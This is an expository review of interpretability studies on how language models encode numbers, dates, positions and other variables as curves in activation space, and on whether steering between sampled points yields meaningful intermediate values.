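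In the closest recent test, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026, *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*) gave models pairs of numbers in scientific and decimal notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, and trained linear probes to read the logarithm of each number from the activation at its last token. In Mistral 7B, the median error was about 2.3% on these prompts and 19% on numbers in scientific papers. The model can therefore combine several tokens into one activation that encodes a number's approximate size.

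This doesn't yet show that 3.5 lies between 3 and 4. In the paper's examples, the numbers written with decimal points are still whole numbers, such as 5.7 × 10², which is 570. A probe with a typical error of 2.3% also couldn't reliably place 42.5 between 42 and 43, which differ by only 2.4%.

Probes also transferred poorly between notations. A probe trained only on ordinary notation had an $R^2$ of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an $R^2$ of 0.34 on ordinary notation. A single probe worked well for both only when its training data included both. If decimals behave similarly, a curve through the whole numbers could miss the decimals even if some other direction represents the size of both.

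Yuchi and colleagues also found that models can represent a number's size without using it well. A probe identified the larger of two numbers more than 90% of the time, but the models' answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time.

Kantamneni and Tegmark asked GPT-J to multiply by 1.5, but they used only even numbers, so every answer was whole. The helix preserved less of the relevant information than principal components did on this task, scoring 5.16 against 6.65.

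No published experiment seems to have directly measured whether a current language model places 3.5 between 3 and 4. One obstacle is that whole numbers and decimals end at different tokens. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (*Number Representations in LLMs*, 2025) dealt with a similar problem for short and long whole numbers by putting an equals sign after each number and reading the activation there. The same prompt format would work for 3, 3.5 and 4.

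### Comparing numbers along one direction

The best reason to expect a meaningful point between two integers comes from tasks that compare numbers. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complete sentences such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The model answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

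The activations for these numbers lie along a visible curve. To find the part that matters for comparison, the researchers searched for a single direction along which swapping the activations' positions between two prompts would swap the outcome. They trained on 128 examples and tested on 400 others. At layer 13, changing only the position along that direction changed the outcome as intended 94% of the time.

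The change affected which number the model selected, but the model still copied that number's value from the prompt. For example, copying the position for 99 into a prompt that asked for the maximum of 12 and 61 made the model answer 12, because it treated the first number as the larger one.

Hindupur and colleagues also found that an attention head then copies the first number's size to the second number's position, where each size has its own direction. Neurons in layer 14 compare the two numbers over limited ranges, such as pairs that are close together, and neurons in layer 15 combine these results into a single answer. Twelve neurons perform much of this computation.

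If this task depends only on position along one direction, the rest of the curve's shape doesn't matter. A point between the positions for 42 and 43 would naturally represent a size between them, and it would make little difference whether a researcher reached it along an arc or a straight line.

But the experiments don't test such small steps. The numbers in the swaps were at least 10 apart, and when the researchers moved activations to chosen positions, they averaged each position over a range of two numbers either side. The model can distinguish 42 from 43, since it answered every pair correctly, but it may use other information to do so. Hindupur and colleagues also caution that they showed this direction is enough to change the answer, not that the model needs it. An earlier paper, *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), found that pushing activations along a number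 direction made models give larger answers, but it counted any larger number as a success, so it doesn't test small steps either.

### Adding months as whole numbers

The waves matter more in addition, even when the question isn't about numbers. Feucht and colleagues copied activations from sums into month questions, and also from month questions into addition problems. When they copied from "six months after August", the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never answered with a month. Across all month questions, it gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

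The activations also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, which a circle of twelve months would put in the same place because both correspond to September. When the model gave the wrong month, it had often still added correctly. Copying the activation from a question it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", into an addition problem produced the correct sum in 63% of cases.

In layer 18, 28 of the MLP neurons (about 0.2%) do most of this addition. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP cut it only to 86%. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, none of which matches a week or a year.

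While the model is working out the answer to these questions, the point between two months would be a sum such as 14.5, not a position on a ring of months. That sum has the same parity problem as 3.5. Feucht and colleagues steered the sums by resetting the waves, but only to whole-number targets, and they had to make the waves ten times their usual size. They suggest that the waves may not be enough to override the rest of the computation.

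### Halfway between 39 and 40

Some evidence suggests that models represent a number's digits rather than its whole value. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) used probes and interventions to argue that each digit has its own circle. They began by observing that models' errors are often spread across the digits of the answer instead of clustering around the correct value. GPT-J's errors fit this pattern. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when it got an addition problem wrong, its answer was 10 too small 46% of the time and 10 too large 28% of the time.

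In a code that represents each digit separately, some midpoints are much more ambiguous than others. Halfway between 42 and 43, the tens digit is 4 and the units digit could be 2 or 3. Halfway between 39 and 40, the tens digit could be 3 or 4 and the units digit could be 9 or 0. The digits alone would then fit 30 and 49 as well as they fit 39 and 40, though a separate signal for overall size could rule out 30 and 49.

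The spacing would differ as well. If the two circles were the same size, 39 and 40 would be about 1.4 times as far apart as 42 and 43, because both digits change between 39 and 40. On the fitted helix, all neighbouring numbers are the same distance apart. Measuring these distances would help show which description is better.

The waves also seem to matter less in some models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4 12B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. They found a set of 22 directions that largely controlled the model's answers to addition and subtraction problems. The 11 directions most like the helix's waves recovered only 23% of this effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. So moving Gemma's activation along a fitted helix would leave much of what determines its answer unchanged.

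Juan and colleagues split the 22 directions into nine that select the digit the model is about to write and 13 that don't. They took pairs of numbers with the same first digit and swapped the 13 directions between them. The first digit stayed the same, but the next one changed to match the other number in 77.6% of cases. The model had evidently computed and stored the next digit before writing the first. To answer 3.5, a model might likewise have to store the 5 while it writes the 3 and the decimal point. The 13 directions would be a good place to look for fractions, although Juan and colleagues tested only whole-number answers.

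### Halfway between 10 and 1,000

Over longer distances, the midpoint also depends on how the model spaces numbers. AlQuabeh and colleagues took numbers near 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, projected their activations onto a line, and measured the ratio of each step between groups to the step before it. The ratio would be 10 if the line kept the true spacing, and 1 if every multiplication by 10 moved the activation the same distance, as on a logarithmic scale.

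Along the first principal component, the ratios in six models fell between 0.54 and 1.33, which is close to logarithmic or even more compressed. Along a direction chosen to match the true values, they ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. Mistral 7B had a ratio of 1.05 by the first method and 14.87 by the second. The compression therefore depends on the direction chosen, and the model might use different directions for different tasks. Hindupur and colleagues found roughly logarithmic spacing along the direction that Qwen uses for comparison.

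On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 10 and 1,000 is 100, not 505, which matters when steering a model partway between distant numbers. The scale makes little difference between neighbouring integers, because the logarithmic midpoint of 42 and 43 is 42.497 and the linear one is 42.5. However, a logarithmic scale puts large neighbouring integers closer together, so noise can more easily hide any position between them.

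### Sensible answers to impossible words

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, argue that models assign meaning to points between the inputs they were trained on. They blended the input vectors for two words, such as "apples" and "bananas", and used the result in place of a word in a question. Llama 3 always answered that this blend was a fruit, but its answer to whether the blend was red moved smoothly between yes and no as the proportions changed. It likewise always called a blend of "cats" and "dogs" an animal, while its answer to whether the blend meowed depended on the proportions.

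When asked for the most common colour, several models answered "green" for blends of "apples" and "bananas", although neither word alone produced that answer. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that the models represent a fruit between the two, with a colour that is neither red nor yellow.

A simpler possibility is that "green" is a reasonable second choice for both words, since some apples are green and so are unripe bananas. It could then score highest in the middle, as unrelated words can in straight-line steering, because red scores badly for bananas and yellow for apples. The comparison with steering is loose because the blend passes through the whole network, but it shows that a new answer in the middle doesn't require a new concept there.

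Models such as Llama 3 take each token's input vector from a fixed table with one row per token, so no text can produce an input vector halfway between the rows for "apples" and "bananas". The model still responds sensibly when given such a blend. A sensible response to an artificial point between 3 and 4 therefore would not show that the model's own activations ever fall there.

The result is still useful for steering, because it shows that a network trained on separate words can still work at points between them, and controlling the output may not require more than that. The argument about the table applies only to the input. At later layers, activations combine information from many words, so a point that looks artificial might resemble an activation that ordinary text produces.

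Marro and colleagues also tested partial inputs by shortening a token's "duration", which reduces the attention it receives. When they shortened all four words in "apple apple apple apple" and asked how many fruits there were, the answer passed through 4, 3, 2 and 1. Across 200 similar prompts, an average of 68% of the possible counts became the top answer at some duration. If the answer had never changed, the figure would have been 26%.

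Numbers in a sum behaved differently. When 37 was shortened in 24 + 37, models tended to respond as though one of its digits had disappeared, which gives 27 or 31. If they had treated it as a smaller quantity, the answer would have fallen gradually from 61 through the fifties and forties. In 79% of the usable cases, the first digit of the answer changed to one consistent with a missing digit, and no unrelated digit was ever the top answer. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because sums such as 24 + 13 have no intermediate first digits to skip. Llama 3, which reads a two-digit number as one token and so has no separate digit to lose, showed the pattern in only 26% of cases.

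## Does interpolation work better when the variable is continuous?

Interpolation seems to work better for continuous variables, but mostly because researchers can sample them more densely. A car can stop anywhere on a hill and a song can come out on any date, so real inputs exist between almost any two samples. With dense samples, a fitted curve is unlikely to be far off in the gaps. By contrast, no day falls between Monday and Tuesday, and Gupta and colleagues found the arcs between weekdays mostly empty. Even for continuous variables, the experiments so far don't show that a model gives distinct meanings to positions between the samples. The best evidence that a model uses a whole curve comes from a discrete variable, the number of characters in a line of text.

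### A sample for every day of the year

With enough samples, the choice of curve hardly matters. Modell and colleagues found a loop for calendar dates that has a sample for every day, from "1st January" to "31st December". On a perfect circle with 365 evenly spaced points, the middle of a straight segment lies inside the circle by 0.004% of the radius, compared with 10% for seven points. Straight segments, a spline and a sine wave would all put the midnight between two dates in nearly the same place. Aliasing is still possible, but only for waves with more than 182 cycles a year.

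The loop doesn't show that a model uses dates this way. It comes from an embedding model, which has no next-word prediction to steer, and nobody appears to have steered a language model along a curve of calendar dates. The experiment also leaves out times within a day, which might fall between neighbouring dates.

The measured shape also depends on which vectors researchers link and which components they keep. Modell and colleagues warn that a wrong link can create a shortcut and cause enormous errors in the distances around the loop, and that researchers often have to remove such links by hand. They also found clear structure in the components they left out. For example, "1st January" and "1st February" share a word, so they might lie close together in dimensions that the loop doesn't include.

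### Moving a song to another year

Release dates are a continuous variable that a language model has to recall. Modell gave Llama 2 7B short strings such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" and read the activation at the last token. The date isn't in the text, so intermediate values don't need extra tokens, whereas a number like "3.5" does.

Modell fitted his functions to half of a set of 29,503 works. If the works were spread evenly from 1950 to 2020, that half would contain one every 1.7 days, although works dated only to the same year would share a value. The functions could bend several times a year if the data supported it.

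At every layer, the feature that a linear readout predicted best was nearly the release date itself. At layer 16, Modell rotated the top five features so that each was close to zero over most of the period. The rotated features roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. A linear readout predicted these rotated features on the held-out works with $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.44. Rotation redistributes predictability among features without changing the total, so the original five should also average about 0.39.

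These values leave a lot of scatter. A single activation gives only a work's rough position on the curve, and if the model had a separate state for each year, the scatter would probably hide the gaps between states. The separation into decades is also hard to interpret, because the rotation selects for features that are active over short stretches. Five such features covering seventy years would each span roughly a decade even if the underlying curve were smooth.

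Modell tested steering with a curve in three dimensions on 1,400 held-out works, 200 from each decade. He asked the model when each work came out, steered it towards every year from 1950 to 2020 at each of the 32 layers, and recorded the probability that its answer fell within two years of the target. Steering worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade of the work. Its effect weakened sharply after layer 15 and was absent from layer 20 onwards. Success also varied considerably with the target year. The model remained about as likely to answer with a year as it was before steering, except when the target was in the 1950s.

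The curve therefore influences the dates that the model gives, but the two-year margin limits what we can conclude about precision. If steering selected only the right decade and the model then spread its probability evenly over those ten years, an average of 44% of the probability would still fall within two years of the target. The targets and answers were whole years, so the experiment couldn't show whether steering to 1987.5 differs from steering to 1987. Asking for the month or season of release could test this.

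The strength of the steering is another reason for caution. Modell added $\alpha\hat\phi(z)$ with $\alpha = 100$. In his formulas, the fitted point $\hat\phi(z)$ is already on the same scale as the activations, so $\alpha = 1$ would move an activation by the distance from the curve's centre to the fitted point. If we take the formulas literally, $\alpha = 100$ moves it a hundred times as far, which puts it far from the curve. In that case, the experiment tests whether steering in the direction of 1987 makes the model answer with a year near 1987. That is useful for controlling the model, but it isn't evidence about activations on the curve.

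Modell also fitted a surface to the latitudes and longitudes of 17,381 places in the United States. Many of its rotated features corresponded to individual states. He steered only along the time curve, so it isn't known whether moving across this surface would change where the model locates a place.

### A car on a hill

Natural inputs fall between the sampled points most clearly in Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network to predict the next video frame from the current frame and the driver's action. An encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers, which are the activations they steered.

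They recorded 100 runs of up to 200 steps, divided the car's range, from −1.2 to 0.6, into 100 bins, and fitted a smoothing spline through the average activation in each bin. Each bin is 0.018 wide, and at top speed the car crosses nearly four bins in one step, so real frames show it at positions throughout each bin. A linear probe recovered the car's position from individual activations with an $R^2$ of about 0.95.

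Position isn't cyclic, but the fitted curve almost closes on itself because frames at the left wall and at the goal produce nearby activations. Straight-line distance between activations is therefore nearly useless for judging how far apart two positions are. A researcher with only a few samples might have drawn a ring and concluded that position was cyclic.

Wurgaft and colleagues steered from −0.4 to 0.4 in 20 steps. The frames decoded along the curve showed the car moving smoothly up the hill, while those along the straight line showed it blurred or in an ambiguous place before it jumped to its destination.

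They also wanted to compare probabilities, as in the language tasks, but this network outputs images. They therefore constructed a readout in which the probability of position $b$ is

$$p_b \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v-\mu_b\rVert}{0.5}\right)$$

where $v$ is the activation and $\mu_b$ is the point for that position on the fitted curve. This readout judges an activation by its distances to the curve. An activation 2.22 units to the side of a straight stretch gets a distribution about 1.7 times as wide as one on the stretch, whatever the rest of the network does with it. Straight-line steering gave wider distributions over position, but part of that result follows from the definition.

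The reverse test has the same weakness. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations whose readouts would follow the behaviour curve. Over 30 pairs of positions, the average distance from the fitted activation curve was 2.22 for straight lines, 0.29 for the paths found by the search, and 0.20 for on-curve paths. But the readout describes a 64-number activation by its distances to 128 points, and the researchers chose that many points so that each readout would correspond to a locally unique activation. A search that matches readouts along the curve therefore has to end up near the curve. The on-curve paths lie on the curve by construction, so their 0.20 presumably reflects how the researchers measured distance.

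The decoded frames are better evidence, because the decoder learned to draw the scene and has no built-in measure of distance from the curve. This doesn't apply to the pictures in Goodfire's interactive version, each of which blends the 20 real frames with the nearest activations. Such a picture blurs wherever those frames show the car in different places, even if the network would have drawn a sharp one. These pictures are more informative about which regions real activations occupy, since a sharp picture suggests that real frames with the car in about that place have activations nearby.

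Even the decoded frames don't test the gaps between samples, because the steps from −0.4 to 0.4 are more than two bins apart and every step is close to a measured average. Researchers could run a harder test on Mountain Car by fitting the curve through every tenth bin and checking whether the activations for the other ninety fall on it. This would test the arcs between the fitted points, which leaving out a day can't do for weekdays.

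### Changing an estimate without changing its width

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, the model has to infer the variable from a series of numbers. After about 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, Llama 3.2 1B's predictions for the next one approximate that distribution. The standard deviation was always 100, and the means were 50 apart.

They started from a mean of 300 and steered towards 500 along the straight line to 700. The predicted mean rose, but the distribution also became much wider. Steering along the spline moved the mean to 500 and kept the width close to its original value. The spline would therefore be better for changing a model's estimate without changing its confidence. Another method, which followed a curve through the directions of linear probes, kept the width steady only between about 300 and 500.

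It isn't obvious why the straight line widens the distribution. The researchers steered at the last layer, where the midpoint's output should be roughly the geometric mean of the outputs at the two ends, as in the weekday example. For exact normal distributions centred on 300 and 700, the exponents combine as

$$\tfrac12\left[(x-300)^2+(x-700)^2\right] = (x-500)^2+200^2$$

The geometric mean is then a normal distribution centred on 500 with the same standard deviation of 100. The model's final rescaling would, if anything, make it narrower. The widening therefore suggests that the model's predictions have heavier tails than a normal distribution. If their probability fell exponentially with distance from the mean, for example, the geometric mean would be flat from 300 to 700.

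If this explanation is right, straight-line interpolation should work much better between neighbouring samples. Normal distributions with means of 300 and 350 share about 80% of their probability, so their tails matter little. The experiment doesn't test this, because its target was a measured mean.

Natural inputs probably do fill the gaps between these means. A series can have a mean of 325, for example. Even series drawn with a mean of 300 vary in their averages. After 100 numbers the standard error is 10, so about one series in 160 would average more than 325. If the activation follows the average of the numbers the model has read, some activations labelled 300 lie more than halfway to 350.

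However, the model doesn't stay on the curve when the mean of its input changes. The researchers gave it 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 and then switched to a mean of 700. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the distribution became wide and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. This resembles the weekday results, where uncertainty moved activations away from the ring instead of around it. The wide distributions produced by straight-line steering may therefore be less unnatural than they look. Comparing the steered activations with those recorded just after the switch would show whether the straight line passes through states that occur in the model without steering.

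### Temperatures and colours in bins

Temperature and colour are examples of how a coarse curve can still steer well. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses 150 prompts about the temperature outside, in degrees Fahrenheit, and about 900 prompts that give a colour's hex code (six characters that encode its red, green and blue components). At layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the temperatures lie along a line, and the colours form a bowl-shaped surface with hue changing around the bowl.

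For steering, that paper divided each range into 5 to 10 equal bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and placed 5 to 10 points on the straight segment between one average and the next. The probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly along these segments, as did those of colour names.

If the temperature prompts cover 150 consecutive degrees, each bin contains 15 to 30 of them. The researchers therefore had natural activations for many temperatures between the bin averages and could have measured how far those activations lay from the straight segments, but the steering results don't include this comparison. The results are also weak evidence about fine positions, because the researchers tracked only seven words for temperature. Probability would shift smoothly from "chilly" to "nice" even if the midpoint were a mixture of its two neighbours. The model would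 need a more exact value to answer how many degrees the temperature would have to fall to reach freezing.

The straight segments for colour probably pass inside the true curve. Suppose hue formed a perfect circle with colours spread evenly around it. The average of each bin would lie slightly inside the circle, and the middle of each segment would lie further inside, at 94% of the circle's radius with ten bins and 76% with five. If the outputs changed smoothly along such a path, the model must also work with activations some way off the circle, so successful steering can't identify the exact curve.

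Modell and colleagues also found a loop of hues in embeddings of English colour names. Before fitting it, they removed the less saturated colours, the brightest ones and some outliers. Distances around the loop matched distances in hue only weakly, so a continuous variable doesn't guarantee an evenly spaced curve.

### Counting the characters in a line

Character counts are whole numbers, but the activations for neighbouring counts may overlap so much that they leave no gaps. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The researchers rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components account for 95% of their variance.

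Probes trained to read the count from a single activation had a typical error of 5 characters, so a probe can read 38 or 47 when the line has 42 characters so far. If these errors come from movement along the curve, neighbouring counts are only about a fifth of a standard deviation apart, and natural activations cover the whole curve. The weekday activations, by contrast, form separate clusters. The errors could also come partly from noise in other directions, because a probe's error doesn't show which way an activation moved.

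A point between the averages for 41 and 42 would then have a natural interpretation as the model's rough estimate of the count. The model also appears to use position on this curve. It represents the width of earlier lines on a second curve, and some of its attention heads compare the two. Let $\phi(i)$ be the vector for a count of $i$, $\psi(k)$ the vector for a width of $k$, and $W$ a matrix of the head's weights. The head computes a score

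$$s(i,k) = \phi(i)^\top W\,\psi(k)$$

The matrix rotates the curves so that the score is highest when the width is slightly larger than the count, which means the end of the line is near. Matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 in the original activations, but the best-matching pairs reach nearly 1 after the rotation.

This computation also works between the samples, without a separate rule for intermediate positions. The score is linear in $\phi$, so the midpoint of the straight segment from 41 to 42 gets the average of their two scores, apart from any rescaling. A single head can confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, but several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the number remaining. Later layers compare this estimate with the length of the next word.

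The researchers tested the curve on a prompt with 42 characters in its current line, where the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. In three early layers, they subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they made the change only within the six-dimensional subspace. Removing that subspace mainly damaged the model's predictions of line breaks.

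These interventions used averages for whole counts, so they didn't directly test 41.5. There is still good reason to expect an intermediate response there, since natural activations already scatter over several counts and the attention heads respond gradually to position. This suggests that whether the concept is continuous may matter less than whether the model's estimate is. A model's estimate of a character count or an average can be slightly off and fall between sampled values, but the model has nothing to estimate when the word "Monday" appears in a sentence.

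### Spacing, gaps and use

For each variable, the table shows how closely spaced the samples were, whether natural inputs fall between them, and how researchers tested whether the model uses the curve.

| Variable | Spacing of samples | Natural inputs in the gaps | Test of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | About 1.7 days on average, if spread evenly | Available, but scatter hides fine gaps | Steering to whole years |
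| Car position | 0.018, or 1% of the range | Yes | Decoded frames at 20 steps |
| Mean of a number series | 50 | Probable, but unmeasured | Steering to a measured mean |
| Temperature | 5 to 10 bins from 150 prompts | Available, but not compared with the segments | Probabilities of seven words |
| Colour | 5 to 10 bins from about 900 hex codes | Available, but not compared with the segments | Probabilities of colour names |
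| Character count | 1 character | Probable, because estimates overlap | Line breaks and attention heads |
| Calendar date | 1 day | Times within a day untested | None |
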